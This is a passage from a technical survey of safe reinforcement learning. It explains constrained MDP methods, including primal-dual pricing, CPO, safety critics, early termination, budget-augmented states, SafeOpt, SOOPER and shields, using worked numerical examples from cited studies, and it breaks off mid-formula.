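An operator who wants a longer deployment can choose a smaller α. For a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent actions without a violation, the risk per action has to be about 0.01 per cent. If the new policy makes some actions three times as common, as in the two-action example, the worst-case term alone requires about 28,500 recorded actions, even if none of them caused a violation. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is 99 days of records without a violation to support three and a half days of deployment.

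## Constrained reinforcement learning that accepts violations while it learns

Conformal policy control requires a trusted reference policy and a log of its results. Many learning problems start with neither. For example, someone training a walking robot in simulation may have no earlier walking policy to imitate. Falls in simulation do no harm, so only the final policy has to meet the constraint. Most algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) aim for this. The same reasoning can apply to real equipment if a supervisor can step in before a violation does harm.

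An agent that knows nothing about its environment can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it at least once, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. To avoid every violation, it needs prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy or a partial model of the environment, which the designer of a new machine may not have. Methods that accept violations can start from a random policy. They are also computationally efficient and work with large neural networks, which helps explain why most modern deep-learning methods for CMDPs belong to this family.

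### A price on violations

The Lagrangian method replaces the cost budget with a price. Let R(π) and C(π) be the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and let d be the budget. At a price λ, which cannot be negative, the agent's objective is

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the Lagrange multiplier that makes this number as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push the number towards minus infinity by raising the multiplier without limit. If the policy is under budget, the opponent's best choice is zero, which leaves R(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest R(π) among policies within the budget.

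In a CMDP the best achievable value is the same whichever side moves first, so an algorithm can search for the policy and the price together. It improves the policy a little at the current price, then updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Algorithms of this kind are called primal-dual methods, after the two quantities they update.

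Suppose a plant has two settings. Over a full day, the ambitious setting saves 5 more units of energy than the cautious one but causes 4 violations, while the cautious setting causes none. The limit is 2 violations a day, so the best permitted policy uses each setting for half of every day and saves 2.5 more units than the cautious setting alone. The table starts with a penalty of zero per violation and a learning rate of 0.5, and assumes the agent finds the best policy for each penalty before the next update.

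| Update | Price | Ambitious setting's saving after the price | Setting chosen | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Ambitious | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Ambitious | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | Cautious | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Ambitious | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | Cautious | 0 |

The correct penalty per violation is 1.25, which exactly cancels the saving, but the updates keep jumping past it. Lowering the learning rate to η = 0.05 does not help. The controller spends the first 13 updates at 4 violations a day, then alternates between 4 and 0 as before. Even a penalty of exactly 1.25 would not settle its behaviour, because every way of dividing the day between the two settings would then be equally good.

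A neural network changes its policy more gradually, but the penalty still adjusts only after violations have increased. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. Under a primal-dual method, the robot roughly met the constraint until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Violations then spiked because the penalty could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high penalty kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

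Fixing the penalty weight in advance was no easier. The four-legged robot violated the safety constraint heavily with a weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. A later variant, PID Lagrangian, adjusts the weight according to the current excess over the constraint limit, how fast that excess is changing, and how much has accumulated. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found that this made training more stable but left final performance about the same in their tests.

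### Limiting the cost of each update

Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. The agent collects runs with its current policy and considers only new policies in a trust region, meaning those whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. It picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. CPO recalculates the penalty weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at each update, so the weight does not lag behind the policy.

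The cost estimate has the same weakness as the reward estimate in ordinary trust-region methods. It adds up the cost advantages of the new policy's actions, but in the states that the *old* policy visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem rules nothing out in this case. The researchers also derive an update that always meets the constraint, but its steps may be too small to be practical.

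The practical algorithm adds further errors. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and it estimates both from a limited number of runs. If a policy causes a violation in 2 per cent of runs, a batch of 50 independent runs contains none 36 per cent of the time, and the algorithm then overestimates how much more cost the constraint allows. A line search shrinks each step until the estimated cost meets the constraint, but it uses the same runs, so it cannot correct this error. If the policy is already too far over the cost limit, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only reduces cost.

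Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations, CPO kept the cost near the limit in every task, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. Newer trust-region methods have the same difficulty. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that approximation errors can make even a recovery update break the constraints. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an extension of CPO, also has to use estimates, because a new policy's exact cost cannot be calculated from runs of the old one.

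### Learned safety critics

Many of these algorithms use a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the total cost that will follow. If violations are rare, the critic is trained on few examples of them and may underestimate the cost. A conservative safety critic is trained to make higher predictions. But if its predictions are raised almost everywhere, the predicted costs of different actions become too similar for the agent to tell which way to change its policy.

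*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an uncertain safety critic that is more conservative where its predictions are uncertain, and doubly so where the predicted cost is also above average. The critic then revises its least certain predictions using similar cases where its predictions are more certain. The researchers report about 40 per cent fewer violations. The table gives average cost per episode, with average reward in brackets, for three simulated driving tasks.

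| Task | No constraint | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |

The 40 per cent figure is close to the fall in average cost on the two button tasks, 37 and 39 per cent, compared with an agent that ignored the constraint. On CarGoal2 the fall was only 6 per cent. Compared with the ordinary critic, the new one had higher costs on both button tasks but earned much more reward, so its main benefit there was avoiding unnecessary caution. If the threshold listed for each task is the cost limit, as it seems to be, the new critic's average cost exceeded it in four of the six tasks.

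### When cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones

The controller in the plant example breaks its limit at every second update, but its totals can hide this. From the second update on, its excess over the budget alternates between +2 and −2, which cancel out. Its savings alternate between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5, the same as the best permitted policy. Over 1,000 such days, its total regret and total violation are both zero, even though it spent 500 days at twice the permitted rate.

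Until recently, the theorems for primal-dual methods measured violation in this way. A typical result was that total violation over K episodes grows no faster than about √K, so the average shrinks towards zero. This is a useful result if cost is something like energy or money, where a saving on one day can pay for an excess on another. But, as Müller and colleagues note, a vehicle that hits a wall does not make up for it by driving too carefully in the next episode. They therefore count only the excess:

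max(0, C(π₁) − d) + max(0, C(π₂) − d) + … + max(0, C(π_K) − d).

By this measure, the plant controller accumulates 1,000 excess violations in 1,000 days. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that algorithms based on linear programming already had guarantees under this stricter measure. Primal-dual methods lacked them because their individual policies keep oscillating.

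Müller and colleagues reduce the swings with two changes. They add a bonus for entropy, a standard measure of how random a policy is, and they pull the price slightly towards zero at each update. The bonus alone is enough in the plant example. If its weight is 2, the agent spends a fraction

1 / (1 + exp(−(5 − 4λ)/2))

of the day on the ambitious setting. It no longer jumps from one setting to the other when the price passes 1.25. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the first three updates give 3.7, 2.8 and 2.0 violations a day, and the controller stays at about 2 from then on.

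For a CMDP with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the total excess grows no faster than about K to the power 0.93. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than any given amount therefore shrinks to zero, but the guaranteed rate is very slow, since halving the bound on the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In simulations of a small random CMDP, the standard algorithm kept breaking the constraint indefinitely, while the new algorithm's swings died down. The researchers tuned the new algorithm's settings by experiment because the settings from the theorem showed a benefit only after many episodes.

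Even this stricter total uses each policy's *expected* cost, so it can be zero even if the agent commits a violation that would end its deployment.

Some newer theorems still allow cancellation. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) prove that regret and total violation both grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps in tasks that continue without resets. Their total lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. The agent keeps a running total and incurs no penalty for a violation while it still has a surplus, so after building up 100 units of surplus it can commit 100 units of violation without penalty.

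### Ending the episode at a violation

A designer can also build the stop into training. In an early-terminated Markov decision process, the episode ends as soon as the agent exceeds its budget, and the agent receives a termination reward, usually negative. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that, in the deterministic case, a low enough termination reward gives this problem the same optimal policy as the original CMDP. If an episode has 32 steps and each earns between 0 and 1, a termination reward of −33 is enough, because any policy that breaks the constraint then ends with a negative total.

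When violations happen by chance, the designer again has to choose how heavily to penalise them. Suppose a safe route earns 5 and a shortcut earns 10, but 1 per cent of the time the shortcut causes a violation and the agent gets only the termination reward. If that reward is −100, the shortcut averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the agent takes it. The agent takes the safe route only if the termination reward is below −490.

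Early stops mean the agent doesn't have to learn how to behave after a violation, but they also limit what it sees. In a maze with lava near the start, a random agent usually dies before it gets far. Sun and colleagues added a network that summarises the agent's recent steps, to help it apply what it has learned to unfamiliar places. In ten attempts at each of two mazes, their agent succeeded ten times in the easy maze and eight times in the hard one. CPO succeeded four times in the easy maze and never in the hard one, while a Lagrangian method succeeded three times in the easy maze and once in the hard one. These scores don't count the training episodes that ended in lava, each of which was a violation.

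They also tested a car task that allowed some cost, but ended each episode at the first unit of cost. The resulting agent had lower costs and earned more reward than one that tracked its remaining cost budget. They acknowledge that this shortcut can fail when a task is impossible without some cost.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent with a safety budget usually needs to know how much of it is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two routes to a goal cross partway. Suppose the agent spends 15 seconds in a danger zone before the crossing and 5 after it on the first route, and 5 before and 15 after on the second. Either route fits a budget of 25 seconds, but switching from the first to the second at the crossing brings the total to 30. An agent that sees only its position at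 the crossing cannot tell whether it is safe to continue on the second route.

In Sauté RL, the agent's state includes the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls with each cost. Once the budget drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step. In theory, if the penalty is infinite, the best policy stays within budget with probability 1, provided some policy can do so. The penalty used in practice is finite, and very large values can cause numerical problems. In one test, they led to more runs going over budget.

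Sootla and colleagues trained several algorithms to swing up a simulated pendulum and then tested each final policy in 100 runs. With the added state and penalty, every run stayed within budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods each exceeded it in some runs. On a double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the average limit by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In a more complex navigation task, a few runs of the Sauté agent also went over budget. The researchers state that their method does not deal with violations during training.

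Their follow-up reduces those violations by starting with a strict budget and gradually raising it, so the agent makes its early mistakes under a tighter limit. A controller can lower the budget again if costs get too high. Sootla and colleagues call this a first step, and consider it nearly impossible to avoid violations completely when the agent learns without a model of its environment.

### Simulated stops and the first real trial

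After many simulated episodes that end at a violation, the agent can estimate how likely each action is to end the episode and how much reward it would then lose. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step, and a shortcut adds 0.5 but has a 1 per cent chance of ending the episode. The agent avoids the shortcut with 100 steps left, when the expected loss is 1, but takes it with 20 steps left, when the expected loss is only 0.2.

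The agent's caution therefore depends on the length of the simulated episodes. Sun and colleagues' maze episodes lasted 32 steps, whereas a controller that acts every five minutes takes more than 100,000 steps a year. Unless the designer adds a large enough termination penalty, an agent trained on short episodes will take risks that aren't worth taking in a long deployment.

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) replace the limit on expected cost with the goal of staying safe for as long as possible. One part of the controller handles the task, and another is designed to keep the system in its safe states. The probability of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly as a number Λ to the power n, so the second part is trained to raise Λ. Increasing Λ from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the chance of staying safe for 1,000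 steps from about 37 to 90 per cent. This objective suits a system that must stop after a violation much better than an average cost does, but the agent still learns by trial and error, and the guarantee applies only to the policies it eventually reaches.

None of these methods protects an agent that starts learning on the real system, because it can learn from a stop only if another episode follows. Practising in simulation first helps, but only with dangers that the simulator includes. Suppose a sensor fails on one real day in 100, the simulator omits this failure, and the agent's response to it always causes a violation. The agent could complete a million simulated days without a violation and still face a 1 per cent risk of a stop on each real day.

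## Methods that aim for no violation while learning

Designers who want safety from the first trial must give the agent some behaviour they already know to be safe and an assumption about how quickly results can change as behaviour changes. The agent uses these to estimate a range of plausible results for each untried action, and takes an action only if even the worst result in its range meets the constraint. Each observation narrows the ranges, so the agent can take more actions over time.

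### SafeOpt: one setting at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to choosing a single setting, such as the position of electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting x with the highest average response f(x), but must never test a setting whose average response is below a threshold h.

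Suppose a machine has settings 1 to 12 and the threshold is 0. The designer knows that setting 3 is safe, and that the average response changes by at most L = 1 from one setting to the next. L is a smoothness constant, usually called a Lipschitz constant. If the response at setting x is at least ℓ(x), the response at another setting x′ cannot be lower than ℓ(x) minus L times the distance between them. SafeOpt therefore certifies x′ as safe if

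ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.

Test results are noisy, so the agent can only estimate each response. It computes a confidence interval for the response at each setting using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. The Gaussian process also predicts the response at untested settings from nearby results. The lower end of the interval is ℓ(x). In this example, testing a setting narrows its interval to within 0.2 of the true response.

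| Setting tested | True response | Interval | Settings it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 2 to 6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 5 to 7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7 only |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2 only |

The agent tests only certified settings. It considers those that could still turn out to be the best, and also the expanders, which would allow a new setting to be certified if their response were at the top of its interval. Of these, the agent picks the setting with the widest interval.

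Setting 2 is an expander, because a response of 1.3 would certify setting 1. The agent keeps testing setting 2 until the lower end of its interval reaches 1.0, and then certifies setting 1. Setting 7 is not an expander, since even a response of 0.7 would not certify setting 8. The agent ends up with settings 1 to 7 and recommends setting 4.

Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper estimate. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-response settings at the edge of the certified set, and those settings could have led to better ones further out.

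SafeOpt's guarantee suits deployments that end at the first violation because it covers the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the agent tests is safe, and after enough tests its recommendation is within a chosen margin of the best setting it can safely reach. If δ is 5 per cent, the agent has at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing the run without testing an unsafe setting. Conformal policy control, by contrast, limits only the average violation rate per action. However, SafeOpt's threshold applies to the average response, so an operator who withdraws the machine after a single bad reading needs a further margin for noise.

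Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on recorded measurements from spinal stimulation of injured rats, ending each run at the first unsafe choice. In both tests, an ordinary optimistic algorithm made an unsafe choice much sooner than SafeOpt. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, the ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation was below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt's first four were all above it. In rare cases SafeOpt also made an unsafe recommendation, probably because people's tastes in films do not exactly fit the model's assumptions.

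#### If the smoothness constant is wrong

Both safety and learning depend on the value of L. If the designer of the example machine enters 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1, the test of setting 4 certifies everything up to setting 9, including setting 8, where the true response of −0.4 is a violation. If the designer enters 2, the agent learns nothing because it can never certify any setting except 3. To do so, it would need to show that the response at setting 3 is at least 2, and the true value is exactly 2.0, which leaves no margin.

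The designer usually cannot measure L directly without testing settings the agent is supposed to avoid. Sui and colleagues note that in practice SafeOpt can do without L and certify a setting when the lower end of that setting's confidence interval is above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also criticises the extra constant and uses the Gaussian process directly. The smoothness assumption is then part of the Gaussian process, whose parameters determine how far a result at one point carries over to its neighbours.

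#### Safe settings the agent never reaches

The true responses at settings 8 to 12 are −0.4, 0.5, 1.4, 2.3 and 3.2. Setting 12 is therefore safe and better than setting 4, but the agent never tries it. To certify setting 9 from setting 7, the agent would need a response of at least 2 at setting 7, but the true response there is 0.5.

More tests do not help, because even if the agent knew the responses at settings 1 to 7 exactly, it could not rule out that every higher setting is unsafe. No algorithm can rule this out without risking a violation, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can safely reach rather than the best overall.

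A second starting point solves the problem. If past operators sometimes used setting 11 safely, the learner can test it, get a lower end of 2.1, and certify settings 9 to 12. A varied record of past behaviour can therefore be more useful to a cautious learner than a long record of the same action.

### Being able to return

SafeOpt can test any certified setting at any time, but a robot has to travel from one place to another, and a place may be safe in itself but impossible to leave. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define a policy as safe if an agent recalled at a random time could return to where it started with at least a user-chosen probability, such as 99 per cent.

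This probability has to account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. If the agent averages these two models, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, it has a 50 per cent chance of never getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar case to show that an agent cannot judge safety from an average model.

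The agent can also fail to get home even if a way home exists in every model. If the return path is on the left in one model and on the right in the other, and a wrong choice is final, the agent gets home only half the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their definition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They instead calculate a lower bound on the chance of returning. They start from the average model and subtract a penalty for each action whose result is uncertain. In the gate example, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt and the bound on the chance of getting home is 0, although the true chance is 0.5. The agent may therefore refuse trips that are safe enough.

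*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines returnability with SafeOpt. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the certified set only if the state's safety estimate is high enough, the agent can enter it in one step from the certified set, and the agent can get back through states that are also safe. A rover would therefore stay off a flat ledge if the only route back were too steep. The agent chooses its next target from the expanders, as in SafeOpt, and takes the shortest safe path there.

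Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach without breaking the constraint or getting stuck. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and the result of each action must be known and certain. The steepness of the ground can be unknown, but a command to go north must always take the rover north, which would not hold on loose sand.

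Later work extended these ideas to systems whose behaviour the agent also has to learn. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) treated continuous states with Lyapunov stability. This method from control theory proves that a system stays under control by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling. Their approach needed someone to reset the system by hand at every time step. It also divided the states into a grid, which becomes unmanageable with many variables.

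### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

When the constraint is a cost budget, the agent can apply the same caution to whole policies. Suppose the budget is 2 violations a day, and the agent estimates that a new policy would cause 1.5, give or take 0.8. The pessimistic estimate is 2.3, so the agent cannot use the policy yet. If data from permitted policies narrow the uncertainty to 0.4, the pessimistic estimate falls to 1.9 and the agent may try the policy. Among permitted policies, the agent prefers those with high optimistic estimates of reward.

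DOPE, an algorithm that Bura and colleagues published in 2022, combines optimism and pessimism in this way for CMDPs. According to Wendl and colleagues, it guarantees safety and near-optimal performance, but only for small problems in which the agent can list every state and action. They also group it with methods that explore to enlarge the safe set before they pursue reward, so the agent may initially perform badly for a long time.

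### SOOPER: a cautious policy as the starting point

Wendl and colleagues at ETH Zurich designed SOOPER for robots with continuous states and actions. The designer supplies a prior policy, which may perform poorly but must keep the expected cost within the budget under every model of the robot that is plausible at the start. This policy can be trained in a simulator or on recorded data, with a penalty for going where the model is uncertain.

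#### Tracking the cost

At each step, the new policy proposes an action. The agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to the predicted cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy to the end. It also adds a penalty for uncertainty in the prediction. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior policy acts. This example leaves out the discount and uses a budget of 10:

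| Step | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | New |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | New |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | Prior |

The agent therefore takes a new action only if it could hand over to the prior policy immediately afterwards and still expect to stay within budget. As the agent collects data, its model's uncertainty shrinks. If the penalty at step 3 falls from 4 to 1, the total falls to 9 and the new policy can continue past the point where it previously had to hand over. The agent can then visit states that the prior policy would have avoided.

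#### Practising in a model

Between real episodes, the agent trains its new policy in a learned model of the robot, where violations do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the agent would have to call the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point.

If a shortcut earns 5 before the agent has to hand over, and the prior policy would earn 20 from that point, the shortcut is worth 25 in total. The agent learns to take a slightly longer route that earns 30 without a handover, but it would learn to accept the handover if every alternative earned less than 25. Because the cost budget is part of the simulated environment, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for violations.

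The agent also receives a bonus for visiting simulated states where its model is uncertain. On the real robot, such visits improve the model, so more actions pass the cost check. The agent therefore explores while it works on its task and does not need a separate exploration phase.

#### What Wendl and colleagues prove

Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second limits regret over N episodes to a constant times

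Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much the data from those episodes could still teach the agent about the robot. The average regret per episode is certain to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. This holds for very smooth systems, where a few observations reveal most of the behaviour.

Sublinear regret is possible, as in conservative bandits, because the limit applies to an expected value, so an unlucky outcome cannot end the run. Here, each episode also starts afresh.

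#### Experiments

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies for five simulated tasks, giving the robot different physical properties from those it would have later. They estimated costs from 128 runs at a time and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning on every task. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limit when controlling a pole on a cart from camera images, and when its prior policy was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

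The real-world test used a small remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. The prior policy came from a simple physical simulation. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. In a second version, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

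This is good evidence that a robot can learn on real hardware under a cost limit, but the car could hit things and still stay within the limit. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at the time, so a gentle touch added little to the total compared with a fast crash. Leaving the permitted area also had a cost. An operator who withdrew the car at its first contact with a tyre might have stopped the experiment early.

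Wendl and colleagues also tested what the prior policy contributes. When they halved the goal's size in a navigation task, agents that learned from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. In another test, where simulated episodes did not end when the prior policy took over, the agent continued to incur high costs because nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on the handover.

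### How the proofs compare with the robots

The proof for SOOPER assumes that the designer knows smoothness constants for the robot's motion, its reward and its cost, as well as a limit on how complex the motion can be. These constants determine the required uncertainty penalty, which can be very large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, each step costs at most 1, and the robot has four state variables with random noise of size 0.1. Even with favourable values for the remaining constants, the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 3,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then produce penalties totalling about 300, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. The agent would never leave its prior policy unless the budget were so large that every policy satisfied it.

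The experiments show that much smaller penalties can work. In tests on the cart and pole, Wendl and colleagues found that a larger penalty made the agent meet the constraint more reliably, while a smaller one let it collect more reward. As with a KL limit, an operator cannot safely search for the right penalty on the real machine.

The proof also requires calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the robot's true behaviour lies within the model's predicted range with high probability. A Gaussian process can guarantee this if its assumptions hold. On the robots, Wendl and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and took the disagreement between them as the uncertainty. This often works, but the theorem does not cover it. If all the data came from a dry floor, every network may wrongly predict normal grip on a wet one, and because the networks agree, the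 estimated uncertainty would be too low.

SOOPER seems to tolerate some departures from the assumptions of its proof. The proof assumes a simple kind of random noise in the robot's motion, but SOOPER stayed within its limits even when the researchers disturbed its commands by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policies were trained without such disturbances.

Resets are a more serious difference from deployment. In the experiments, the car returns to a starting position after each episode, whereas a controller in an occupied building runs continuously. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem, along with constraints that must hold in particular states instead of on average.

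### Checking many models instead of adding a penalty

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic penalties often make agents too cautious. Their agent randomly samples many possible models of the robot and considers only policies whose expected cost in every model is below the budget by at least a margin. Such a policy is also safe on the real robot if one of the sampled models is close enough to it. As data arrive, the agent trims each model to fit the latest confidence range, and the test becomes less strict.

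The theory can require a very large number of models. Suppose a random model has an 8.2 per cent chance of being close enough in any one state variable. With four variables, the chance that it is close enough in all of them is 0.082⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent then needs about 66,000 models for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is close enough. With eight variables, it needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues accept that their bound can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

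They also replace the exploration bonus with a requirement. In each episode, the agent maximises reward among safe policies that are expected to provide a minimum amount of information. If the policy that looks best already provides that much, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best policy it has found. Their theorem guarantees that this policy is close to the best the agent can reach by gradual, safe changes from its initial policies. There may be a better policy that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones, as with setting 12 on the example machine.

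In two simulated balancing tasks, the method met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. When the agent checked its policy against only the average model, it broke the constraint in both tasks, as expected from Moldovan and Abbeel's argument. On a real race car, the method improved on its prior policy and stayed within the limit over three seeds. The hardware version used neural networks, so, as with SOOPER, the proof does not fully cover the version that was tested. It also depends on resets.

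### Cheaper calculations

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so twice the data takes eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes the running totals only for states close to it, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. The paper's algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, otherwise follows the earlier approach and certifies states that are safe, reachable and returnable.

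The simpler estimate averages over neighbours within distance λ, which can introduce an error of up to L × λ that more data cannot remove. With the constants used in the experiments, L = 0.08 and λ = 1, the agent always has to allow for an error of 0.08. It therefore enlarges its certified set more cautiously and needs more measurements than it would with a Gaussian process.

Murali and colleagues tested the method on a map of Martian terrain, divided into 40 by 40 cells, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier Gaussian-process method. The new method caused no violations and the Gaussian-process method caused one, a difference too small to show that either is safer.

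They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. The first number is hard to interpret because the map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. The earlier method used a rule that ends exploration early once the best policy no longer heads for the edge of the certified area, which would explain part of the gap.

The shorter computing time helps a rover with a small processor, but the extra measurements are a disadvantage if each one requires a drive across real terrain. Both methods assume that every command moves the rover exactly as planned, and CoLSAFE-MDP requires advance knowledge of how sharply the slope can change from one cell to the next.

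## Fallback policies and mentors

The methods in the last section make the learner check its own actions, although SOOPER can also hand over to a prior policy. A designer can instead let the learner propose any action and have a separate program or person prevent violations. This guard may block an action, change it or take control. A mentor shows the agent what to do when the agent requests help.

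### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the guard before learning begins. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which water levels use the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch.

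The designer writes these rules in a formal language and adds a rough model of the tank, in which an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. A program then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst flows the model permits. It finds every situation from which the agent can keep to the rules whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that lead to such situations.

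Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the agent could not close it again in time.

The model can omit anything that does not affect the rules, such as the heater's energy use, which keeps the calculation small. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. But their safety proof covers only environments that fit the model. For example, if a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can make the tank overflow.

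A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. With replacement, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the blocked choice. A penalty discourages unsafe choices but may not eliminate them. Alternatively, the agent can credit the blocked choice with the reward that the replacement earned, but it may then learn to choose "open" at 95 litres because the shield always changes this to "closed". Either way, the final policy may contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

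In simulations, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. A simulated car never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing into walls at the end of training without one. In a grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions, with no penalty for blocked ones, found the best route. The shields for the grid worlds used exact models, so those results don't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

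### Correcting an action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the model from data. One of their motivating cases is a cooling system in a data centre, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. A neural network reads the state and estimates how much each part of the action will change a safety reading in the next step. If these estimates form the list g, the prediction for action a is

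next reading = present reading + g · a,

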